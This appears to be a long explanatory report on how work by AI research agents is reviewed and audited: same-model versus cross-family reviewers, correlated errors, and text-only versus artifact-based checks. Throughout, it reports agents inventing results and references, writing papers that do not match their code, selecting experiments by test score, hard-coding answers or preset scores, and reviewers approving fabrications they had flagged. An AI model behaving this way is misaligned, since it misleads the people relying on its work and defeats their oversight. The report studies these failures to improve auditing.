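Srinivasan and colleagues describe what happened as diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané ran an experiment in which students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85 percent reported it before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening.

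The bystander comparison fits an agent that sees a problem and leaves it to someone else. It fits Agon's empty files less well, because the students all heard the emergency, while none of Agon's agents had opened the files. An agent may also leave a problem alone because it was instructed to work on its own module, rather than from a bystander's motives. In that case, a different instruction could be enough to change its behavior.

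### Cheaper ways to close a gap

A short script could have opened each of Agon's metrics files, rejected any without numbers and compared the six key values with their thresholds. Several systems now run such checks in code. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) looks up each experiment in a tracking database and blocks any claim that lacks the required records. Sun and colleagues report that this cut false claims from 100 percent to zero.

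How much a check in code establishes depends on what the code inspects. In *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026), a claim can enter the paper only after passing a gate in code. Across 16 tasks, the full system's rate of unsupported claims was 8.4 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary research prompt, and removing the evidence gate raised the rate by 5.4 points. But the scoring script counted a claim as supported if it came with a trace of evidence, which the system is designed to produce. Xia and Wang's example of a gate for claims about effectiveness checks only that three kinds of file exist, so Agon's placeholder files would have passed a gate like that.

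*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) uses stricter rules. Scripts run before any model reads the work, no model can waive a failed script, and missing evidence counts as a fault. In a computational chemistry project, the first audit blocked further submissions because files did not match their recorded fingerprints. Over 21 audits, the system raised 23 distinct problems and later confirmed that 20 were closed. There was no comparison group, so the project might have found these problems without the system. An audit of CrossAudit's own code then found that nothing called the program meant to verify approvals, and that another check could never trigger. Dong and Chen fixed both. A check assigned to code can therefore also go undone unless someone tests it with a bad file.

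Code can also perform a check that agents are free to make but never do. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested office workflows where a specialist agent could ask what the person requesting information was allowed to see. The agent never asked in any of the 90 runs, and in 70 of them restricted information reached someone without permission. After a repair that passed the person's permissions along automatically, 20 new runs had no leaks. Ma and colleagues list a "verification vacuum" among the risks of dividing work, but they did not test it directly.

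Another remedy is to give each gate a named owner. In ARIS, Yang and colleagues tell a reviewer to look for "phantom results", claimed numbers that do not match the output files. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team of six, four of whom also worked on Agon, give their reviewer more power in *AgonAlpha*. The system has only two roles, one that proposes formulas for trading shares and a reviewer that looks for grounds to reject them. The reviewer can rerun any simulation and set a formula's score to zero if it confirms that the evidence is false.

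The reviewer audited 24 reports and used this power twice, once because a report contained metrics copied from a different candidate. Agon's auditor missed a similar kind of fault. Ye and colleagues do not report how many faults the reviewer overlooked. An outside platform supplied the scores, which makes them easier to check than most research results. Ye and colleagues also turned one of the reviewer's warnings, about near-duplicate formulas, into an automatic gate.

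An auditor can itself be audited. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system of GPT agents that select and read papers for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. A Claude agent then audits their decisions. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers, though agreement doesn't prove that either agent is right. The disagreements on full papers arose where the auditor could not open the text, so a second auditor needs at least as much access as the first.

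The auditor in *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials science, does one of the checks that Agon lacked, which is whether the agents have silently dropped any of the specified tasks or evaluation criteria. But the auditor works from a structured view of the project, and if that view lists an empty file as a result, it could repeat Agon's mistake. Ana could test any auditor by occasionally replacing a results file with an empty one and seeing whether the draft still passes.

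## Whether an AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots

An auditor with the right task and files can still miss an error for the same reason the author made it. A *self-review blind spot* is an error that a reviewer misses because of a model, context or assumptions it shares with the author. For example, Ana's planner and reviewer both overrate the same well-known filter.

### Four degrees of independence

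Ana could have the executor's draft reviewed in four ways, each leaving the author and the reviewer with less in common.

1. *The same agent rereads its work.* The executor checks the draft in the conversation where it wrote it, so all its earlier reasoning is still in its context.
2. *The same model reads the draft in a fresh context.* The reasoning is gone, but the reviewer has the same knowledge and the same false beliefs.
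3. *A different model from the same developer reads it.* A larger or newer model may know more, though it probably learned from much of the same data.
4. *A model from another developer's family reads it.* Its training differs more, although both developers' models learned from a lot of the same public text.

Which models belong to the same family is a matter of judgment. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts the base version of Llama 3 and the version with further training as separate families because they often behave very differently.

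### Three premises

The argument for a reviewer role has three premises:

1. The reviewer's misses are not the author's misses.
2. The reviewer is willing to reject bad work.
3. The author responds well to criticism.

The reviewer has to notice the weak baseline and object to it, and the executor has to fix it. If the reviewer notices the problem but approves the draft anyway, or objects and the executor changes something else, the error still reaches Ana. Choosing a more independent reviewer mainly helps with noticing the problem.

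### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss a share *p* of errors, and let *c* be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one checker's misses don't help to predict the other's, and 1 means that both miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

p² + c·p(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to shared misses. If each checker misses 20 percent of errors, both miss the same 4 percent when c = 0 and the same 12 percent when c = 0.5. When c = 1, both miss the same 20 percent, so the reviewer adds nothing.

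A reviewer can only help with errors that the author left in. Dividing the formula by p gives the share of those errors that the reviewer also misses, which is p + c(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the reviewer would miss 60 percent of the errors in a real draft, compared with 20 percent in a general test.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports enough data to estimate c for two reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. One review by the same model in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. With the formula adjusted for unequal miss rates, the estimated correlation is about 0.31.

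The correlation could be higher for errors an author makes unintentionally. Claude planted these errors on purpose, so they don't include mistakes it makes because it believes something false. The scoring was also rough, because a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords. It could credit a reviewer who flagged the right line for the wrong reason.

### Rereading or starting afresh

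*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reported that most of the models it tested failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. This blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning training, according to the summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), and it was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led some models to correct it, so they were able to correct the error but did not do so unprompted.

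If an AI reviewer misses errors because the work is labeled "my own output", a fresh context should solve the problem. Song argued this in *Cross-Context Review* and reported that fresh sessions found more errors. Song reused that data in a later experiment but excluded one run whose findings might not have been genuine model output. The gain was then smaller and no longer statistically significant.

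| Reviewer of Claude's texts | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second review | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |

The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. The reviewers in the last four rows saw only the text, while the same-session reviewers could also see the original request. Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse. Asking an agent to recheck the same work therefore seems a poor use of money.

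The fresh session also found much the same errors as the old one. On average, both sessions found 60 percent of the errors that either found, which is no lower than the overlap between two fresh sessions (52 percent). The overlap between Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4, which was also given the original request, was 46 percent. Changing the model seems to have reduced the overlap more than changing the context did, although Song did not test this difference for significance.

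A reviewer on the same model as the author can still be useful if it does something the author did not. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), the reviewer can compare several attempts at the task and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on a single claim, look up a source the author skipped, or follow a checklist based on past failures. Ana's reviewer might know no more about spam filters than the planner, but a search for newer baselines could still expose the mistake.

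### Do models favour their own work?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026) pointed out a basic flaw in early tests of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. A strong model that always prefers its own answer to a weak model's may be right.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study from November, avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own answers, so by this measure a sibling model is hardly more independent than the author. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern among judges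 that read images, with a preference in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AI judges favoured their own answers even when marking against a list of specific requirements. The bias was stronger for answers that the judge recognised as its own.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, however, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, which removes most clues of style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring. But they gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own and lower scores to anything labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Some of the bias on written text may therefore come from a familiar style. Ana should leave the author's name off the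 draft, but that may not make a same-model reviewer neutral.

Ranking one's own answer too highly is different from missing an error in it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether verifiers miss errors in answers to questions about medical images. The verifiers did not know which model had produced an answer, and the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every verifier was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from the same model as the verifier. This is the best evidence here for a blind spot that persists in a fresh context.

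### Errors that different models share

Models from different developers also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (June 2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second, roughly double the baseline rate or more. More accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

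*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even more agreement. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent, but the majority often outvoted it. All 15 failed on the remaining 1.6 percent, which means about a sixth of the best model's errors were shared by every other model.

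*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models were wrong on the same six questions. The sample was too small to show that they chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

None of these agreement rates can serve as c in the formula. They measure how often two models agree when both have failed, while c depends on how often both fail together. When both models give the same wrong answer, there is a separate danger, because Ana sees no disagreement that would prompt her to look more closely.

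People and models also seem to miss some of the same bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on real code changes with known bugs. The first five findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before the code was merged, and 64.2 percent of those that people had missed and that came to light only afterwards.

### Same-model and cross-family review compared

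A direct comparison between a model reviewing its own work and a different model reviewing it has to use the same drafts for both. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using 116 medium or hard programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a program for every problem, then each reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code, and it wrote the final version itself.

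| Author → reviewer | Passed before | Fixed | Spoiled | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude → Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude → GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

The cross-family reviewer did better than the same-model reviewer only on GPT-5.5's programs, which suggests that independence is not the main factor. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's ten failures than Claude did, and it broke four times as many good programs. GPT-5.5 also fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a same-model reviewer can still be quite useful when the author makes many mistakes.

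The results fit the idea that the reviewer's ability matters more than its model family, as Jiang and colleagues found for verifiers of plans. But this may not really have been review, because a reviewer that writes the final program can ignore the draft and solve the problem again. Claude working alone passed 106 problems at $0.23 each, while a GPT-5.5 draft with a Claude review passed 104 at $0.44 each. Someone who can use both models would therefore do better to have Claude write the program without a review.

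Song's experiment has the same difficulty. One fresh Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two fresh Claude reviews. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so the gain may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing families. On the 29 texts where a full comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another family, scored slightly below Claude reviewing its own work in the same session.

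The best reviewer may also depend on the material. On code, the fresh Claude session had a higher F1 score than any reviewer from another family (40.7 percent, against GPT-5.4's best score of 37.2). On tutorials, every reviewer from another family beat every version of Claude. Language might explain part of this, because many of the fresh Claude reviews were in English while the scoring program looked for Korean keywords.

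Software developers can also have one agent write the code and another write the tests. If a single agent does both and misreads the task, its tests may repeat the mistake, and the code will then pass. AgentCoder, a system for writing programs, has a separate agent write the tests. The agents in DeployBench chose their own tests and often tested the wrong thing, but that experiment had no separate test writer for comparison. Separate agents should help most if the test writer works from the requirements without seeing the code. Even then, two agents running on the same model may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

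### Willingness to reject

A reviewer can be strict without being able to tell good work from bad. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models judged 1,090 pairs of programs, each with one correct and one wrong program by the same author for the same request. Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones.

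The share of wrong programs a reviewer rejects, minus the share of correct ones it rejects, measures how well it tells them apart. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that rejects at random scores 0, however often it rejects. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. Telling a lenient reviewer to be harsher would therefore probably make Ana lose many good drafts for each bad one it stopped.

In the code review study, Claude Opus 5 found 72 percent of known bugs on average, up from 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. This seems hard to reconcile with the *BOBA* result, but the two experiments tested different tasks. An agent that lists five possible bugs can include the real one without deciding whether the change is acceptable, while a reviewer acting as a gate has to make that decision. The reviewers in *BOBA* also had limited information about each request. Where possible, then, a reviewer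 should report specific faults that someone can check, and its overall verdict should count for less.

AI reviewers sometimes notice a serious problem in a paper and approve it anyway. Sun and colleagues cite the BadScientist experiment, in which an agent made up data and embellished the results. Panels of different AI models accepted up to 82 percent of the papers written with its most successful strategy. Adding an integrity check raised the acceptance rate from 37 to 58 percent, as reviewers flagged the fabrication and still recommended acceptance. In SoundnessBench, which Sun and colleagues also cite, AI judges with a standard prompt rated 74 percent of low-soundness submissions as sound.

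An AI judge can also become too lenient as authors improve. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes tests by the Center for AI Safety on 240 real freelance projects. The center tuned an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models' work. When it graded newer models' work, the judge overstated the success rate of GPT-5.5 almost threefold and that of Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

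In the same tests, the agents worked with an AI critic that opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the money ran out. The center credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. An AI critic may therefore help improve a draft even when its final approval is weak evidence of quality.

Agon's reviewers had the opposite fault when judging ideas and tended to discard risky ones. Sun and colleagues say the reviewer has this bias by default, so the system has to suppress it in every evaluation. A reviewer can therefore be too lenient about evidence and too strict about risky ideas, and changing its overall strictness would not correct both.

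### How authors respond to AI criticism

The agent that refines ideas in Agon accepted all criticism, even when it was wrong. Sometimes a reviewer that had read only the abstract of an existing paper wrongly claimed that the paper already covered the idea, and the refiner changed the idea without checking. After several rounds of this, the idea had become a safe and uninteresting benchmark proposal.

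Sun and colleagues call this "obedient refinement". Combined with the conservative reviewers, it makes the research less ambitious with each round of review. The results in their two main tables conflict on whether a better prompt can fix this.

A reviewer from another model family may bring a new kind of objection into this loop. In Song's experiment, about 9 percent of the false findings by outside reviewers seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the text did not exist. If Ana's reviewer did not know about the new filter and said it did not exist, an executor that complied might remove it from the draft.

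The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* was more selective, at least early on. Across five projects, a critic raised 119 points about the agent's candidate questions, and the agent adopted 89 fully or in part. Its instructions required it to verify any earlier work the critic cited and to give reasons for each decision. The critic and the agent were different OpenAI models.

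Claude Opus 5.5 later reviewed the finished drafts and reran the analyses. The agent adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings fully and the other 11 in part. At least one of these changes was a clear improvement. In a comparison the agent had planned, scrambled data produced effects just as large as the satellite data did, but the draft's abstract still presented the result as a gain. After the review, the paper reported that the gain "was not established".

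The author agent may have accepted all 40 of the second reviewer's findings because they were sound, since the reviewer had the records and could recompute the results. Or it may have deferred to the reviewer, as Agon's refiner did. Nobody counted how many findings were wrong, so the adoption rate doesn't show which explanation is right. A simple test would be to add a few false objections to the real ones and see which the agent rejects.

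Authors can also agree to a change and then not make it. Kong and colleagues list this among the known problems with replies to reviewers, so someone has to compare the revised draft with the authors' promises.

### What different families still share

Two models from different companies can receive the same flawed material. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewer agents often see the same trail of evidence as the writer and so check whether the paper is consistent with itself. In one example, The AI Scientist set out to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. The new method was more accurate but used more computation, yet the paper presented it as an improvement in efficiency and cited accuracy as the main evidence. A reviewer from any model family could find that the methods and results matched and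 miss this problem unless it checked them against the original goal.

Later agents can also adopt the conclusions of earlier ones. In an earlier pilot by Song, a verifier and a director could see what previous agents had concluded and only confirmed it. Agon tries to prevent this by having two models score ideas and reviews independently.

Models from different companies may also favour the same kind of writing. Reviewers built on several companies' models gave a high score to the Agon draft that people found absurd. In another comparison that Sun and colleagues cite, AI reviewers gave three papers an average of 7.73, while human experts gave them 6.01. The gap was largest for scientific rigour and writing quality, and almost absent for code quality. An author that keeps revising to suit such reviewers can raise its score with all of them without improving the paper.

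Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the final versions of the five papers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. Their overall scores averaged 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, respectively, but both rated the papers high on correctness and low on novelty and clarity, as Claude had done with the first drafts. The papers may really have those strengths and weaknesses, or the models may share a standard that experts would not accept. Adding more AI reviewers can't show which explanation is right without human ratings of the same papers.

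Ana could therefore replace her reviewer with the best model from another company, and it might still approve the weak baseline. The new reviewer would read the same draft, which mentions only the two filters it compares.

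## What the reviewer is given to check: the paper, or the code and data

Suppose Ana's executor had tested only the new filter and taken the old filter's figure of 91 percent from the paper that introduced that filter. It would have written the same two-page draft, reporting 91 and 94 percent, and the draft would contain no contradictions. A reviewer with only the draft could not tell that the two numbers came from different sets of messages.

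In *text-only review*, the reviewer receives only the manuscript. It can judge whether the claims fit together, whether the method suits the question and whether the result is plausible, but it can't compare the claims with what the agents ran. In *artifact-based review*, the reviewer can make that comparison because it also receives the code, the logs, the results and sometimes the data. A good text-only reviewer might doubt Ana's baseline, but an artifact-based reviewer could settle the question by opening the results file, which has an entry for only one filter.

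People who read only the text have the same limitation. The team found the overlap between the training and test sets in The AI Scientist's workshop paper only when they read the code.

### Predicting acceptance is not detecting error

The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer also reads only the PDF. To validate it, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's actual decisions on submitted papers. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in the underlying model's training data, and another set from 2025, which could not have been. They compared it with human reviewers using data from NeurIPS 2021, where the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees.

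| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives about 50 percent. The Automated Reviewer does as well as a human committee by this measure, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake. One human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted. The Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that people rejected, which is the worse mistake if the reviewer's job is to keep bad work out. Lu and colleagues note that the comparison isn't exact, because the two conferences receive different papers.

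Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the reviewer can find errors. Committees reject papers for other reasons, such as a small contribution or unclear writing, and they accept papers whose errors nobody could see in the manuscript. If 10 of 1,000 submissions contained invented results, missing all ten would lower the reviewer's agreement with the human decisions by at most one percentage point. High agreement would therefore be weak evidence of how well the reviewer handles papers by AI agents if agents invent results more often than people do.

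Planting known errors is a more direct test. Torres (2026), in *No. 032* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, summarises an October preprint in which four language models reviewed 200 papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. When the researchers planted one flaw in each paper, the models found between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of the flaws. Their verdicts also varied widely. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of the papers. Another did so for all of them, so its verdicts can't help anyone choose between papers.

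A better model may well find more of these planted flaws, but it will not help with a flaw that nothing in the paper reveals.

### Faults that the paper does not show

*The more you automate, the less you see* describes controlled experiments on such faults in The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The researchers randomly flipped the labels of 20 or 30 percent of the test examples, which limited any valid result to about 80 or 70 percent accuracy. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100 percent three times and 97 percent once. The logs and code showed that in these runs it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own. Its papers sometimes failed to mention this, so a reader who didn't know about the flipped labels would have seen only an excellent result.

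Selective reporting is even harder to see. In another test, the researchers gave The AI Scientist-v2 sets of five finished experiments and had it choose one to take forward. When the test scores agreed with the results on the training and validation data, it never chose the worst experiment. When the researchers reversed the test scores, it chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49 percent of 200 trials, because that experiment now had the best test score. Every sentence of a paper about the chosen experiment could be accurate, because the fault is in how the system chose it over the other four, and the paper need not mention that choice.

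The researchers then built an AI auditor and tested it on four kinds of fault, with 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty. Where a fault was rare or absent in the systems' own work, the researchers added it by hand.

| The auditor receives | Faulty projects it flags | Sound projects it flags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| The paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

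With only the paper, the auditor was guessing. The logs and code helped a great deal, but the accuracy figure understates the problem of the remaining false alarms, because half of the test projects were faulty and real ones may be faulty less often. If 10 of 100 projects have a given fault, the auditor with full access will flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in four will be right. Someone still has to confirm each flag, which the logs and code make possible.

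### 117 papers with their files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared the two kinds of review on complete projects. They asked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, to carry out research on 13 topics in computer science, three times each. Each agent worked alone, from the idea to the paper. The 117 papers then went through three assessments:

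- The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, scored each paper from 0 to 10.
- All three coding agents reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and results. They could read the files but not change them, which kept a reviewer from altering the evidence, as TeamBench's verifiers tried to do.
- Two of the researchers inspected each paper together with its files and the AI reviews.

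Given only the manuscripts, the Stanford reviewer scored Claude Code's papers 5.45 on average, between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human submissions to ICLR 2025. This may be less impressive than it looks, because the reviewer scored the accepted and rejected papers only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart. It also favoured accepting 52 percent of the papers that people had rejected, the same share as the Automated Reviewer.

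Scores fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points when the reviewers could open the files, but the set of reviewers had also changed, so the drop may partly reflect who was scoring. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign of problems that could not be seen in the manuscripts. Codex gave an average of 2.89 and Kimi Code 5.69, a much larger difference than the drop. With Kimi Code as the only reviewer, the average for all three authors would have risen above the manuscript-only score.

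The faults that people confirmed are better evidence.

| Share of papers with the fault | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too little evidence, such as one small dataset | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or the paper | 21% | 18% | 33% |

A reviewer can find some of these faults without the files. Anyone can look up a reference, and a careful reader can see that a study used one small dataset. Codex often called its own papers pilot studies. But a reviewer who has only the paper can't check whether it matches the files. One of Claude Code's papers, on the steps a compiler uses to optimise programs, reported an evaluation on 87 benchmarks, but the files supported only 20. Some of Kimi Code's papers reported baselines that the agent had never run,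 as in the invented version of Ana's project.

The Stanford reviewer's highest score for a Kimi Code manuscript was 5.3, for a paper on protecting private data in compressed models. All three reviewers with access to the paper's files gave it 0, the score their guidelines reserve for fabricated or trivial work.

However, reviewers with file access may not use it well. Under the guidelines, reviewers had to compare every number in a paper's tables with the results file and reject papers that didn't match. Yet the compiler paper averaged 5.33 from the reviewers with file access, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. Agon's auditor failed in a similar way when it counted the metrics files without opening them.

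The study covers only computer science and uses models from early 2026. Newer agents may fabricate less. The three agents also fabricated at different rates, so no single rate applies to AI research in general.

### Turning criticism into a test

A much larger experiment produced a way to combine the two kinds of review. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories work together for twelve weeks, according to Maier (2026). People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and started a journal in the final week.

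The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation. They score about 0.06 on the previous section's measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The journal's editor, itself an agent, said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The objections to the corrected drafts weren't exactly false, since a disclosed limitation is still a limitation, but an editor could not have used them to tell which authors had fixed the problem.

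When the money for referees temporarily ran out, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead, and within 15 minutes it found that the code didn't match the claims in any of them. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third contained a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

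A guest editor then wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' criticisms and ran the scripts on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

These figures make text-only review look more useful. A referee that can't confirm a problem can still suggest where to look, and about half of the major objections turned out to be fatal. Still, an author who accepted every major objection and ignored the minor ones would have abandoned many sound conclusions and missed some serious errors. The method only works for criticisms that a script can test, and the script itself can have bugs.

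Ana could use the same approach. If her reviewer objects that the baseline looks old, the executor can test the objection by running a newer filter on the same 2,000 messages, so nobody has to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

The study also compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints. The agents' papers scored about two points higher out of 10 for experimental rigour. But two Gemini models gave these scores after reading only the text, and in another part of the study all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a basic test with scrambled words, so the higher score may partly reflect how rigorous the papers sound.

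### Papers with no experiment behind them

An agent can also write a paper without running anything. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed the agent described in the previous section to do this. The AI reviewers that accepted many of its papers were o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. The researchers calibrated these reviewers on ICLR 2025 so that their acceptance standard would resemble a real conference's, and used GPT-5 to look for signs of misconduct.

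Asking for the results file would expose the simplest of these papers, because there would be no file. It would also help with agents that invent results without being told to deceive. Their output needs checking even when the prompt forbids fabrication. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a set of 201 open-ended machine learning tasks, included the instruction "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data", but its evaluators still found invented results. Zhang and colleagues likewise required their agents to use real, verifiable references, yet most of Kimi Code's papers contained false ones.

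### How deep the check has to go

A reviewer may have access to some or all of the files, and the files can also contain fabrications. One of Kimi Code's papers described a method for adapting an image model to new conditions. Its code contained preset scores, and the program produced each "measurement" by picking a random number close to one of them. The paper agreed with the results, and rerunning the program would have produced similar numbers. Someone had to read the code or test the method independently to expose the fabrication.

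Ana's figure of 91 percent could be misleading for several reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| How the 91 percent got into the draft | A check that would expose the problem |
|---|---|
| The executor copied it from an old paper and recorded no result for the old filter | Compare the draft with the results file |
| The executor typed it into the results file | Rerun the script |
| The script prints a number near 91 without running the old filter | Read the script |
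| The script trains the old filter on 800 messages instead of 8,000 | Compare the script with the plan |
| The training messages include copies of test messages | Examine the data |
| The old filter really scores 91 percent, but newer ones do better | Search for newer filters and run them |

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) similarly separates auditing code, results and data, with an experiment for each. The researchers checked the auditor's judgments against tests written by scientists for the code, reruns for the results, and deliberately planted faults for the data, so they never relied on another model's opinion. The code experiment had 81 defective programs and 150 correct ones from 16 scientific fields. The auditor saw the description of each task but not the tests.

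Even these labels may contain mistakes. Experts who examined the underlying benchmark found contradictory instructions and tests so strict that they rejected correct solutions. An auditor that approved one of those solutions would be scored as wrong.

To detect selective reporting, a reviewer needs the full history of a project as well as its final files. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting violations of research integrity, gives one agent the complete record of what the research agent did. That agent proposes possible violations, and a second agent checks each one against the record. A violation is anything that makes the research look more successful without making it more sound. This includes leaving out attempts only because they didn't work, which a reviewer couldn't see from the paper alone. RIDAR reports a violation only if both agents agree, which should reduce false alarms but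 may also discard some real violations.

Deeper checks take more time and computing. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a reviewer could rerun all five studies because the computations could run on a laptop. Few reviewers could afford the computing needed to repeat the training of a large model. Reading also takes time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output. Comparing a draft with a results file is quick enough to do every time, but a project manager may have to reserve full reruns for the results that matter most.

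### An integrity audit in four parts

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, turned several of these checks into one procedure. They work at Google, and they built both the audit and ScientistOne, a system that runs research projects and writes papers about them. The audit takes a finished paper, its code and its list of references, and runs four checks:

1. *Score verification.* A language model finds the main score in the paper. The audit then runs the submitted program through the benchmark's official scoring program. The paper passes if the two scores agree, within a tolerance for random variation.
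2. *Specification violations.* Language models compare the code with the rules of the task. They look for tricks such as storing the answers to known test cases or exploiting the way the scoring program works. The audit asks several times and takes the majority verdict.
3. *Reference verification.* The audit looks up each reference in several scholarly databases, and a language model examines the near misses, such as a real identifier attached to an invented description.
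4. *Method and code.* A language model reads the method section next to the code and judges whether they describe the same algorithm. Leaving out details is acceptable, so the paper fails only if the algorithm is fundamentally different. This check also goes by majority vote.

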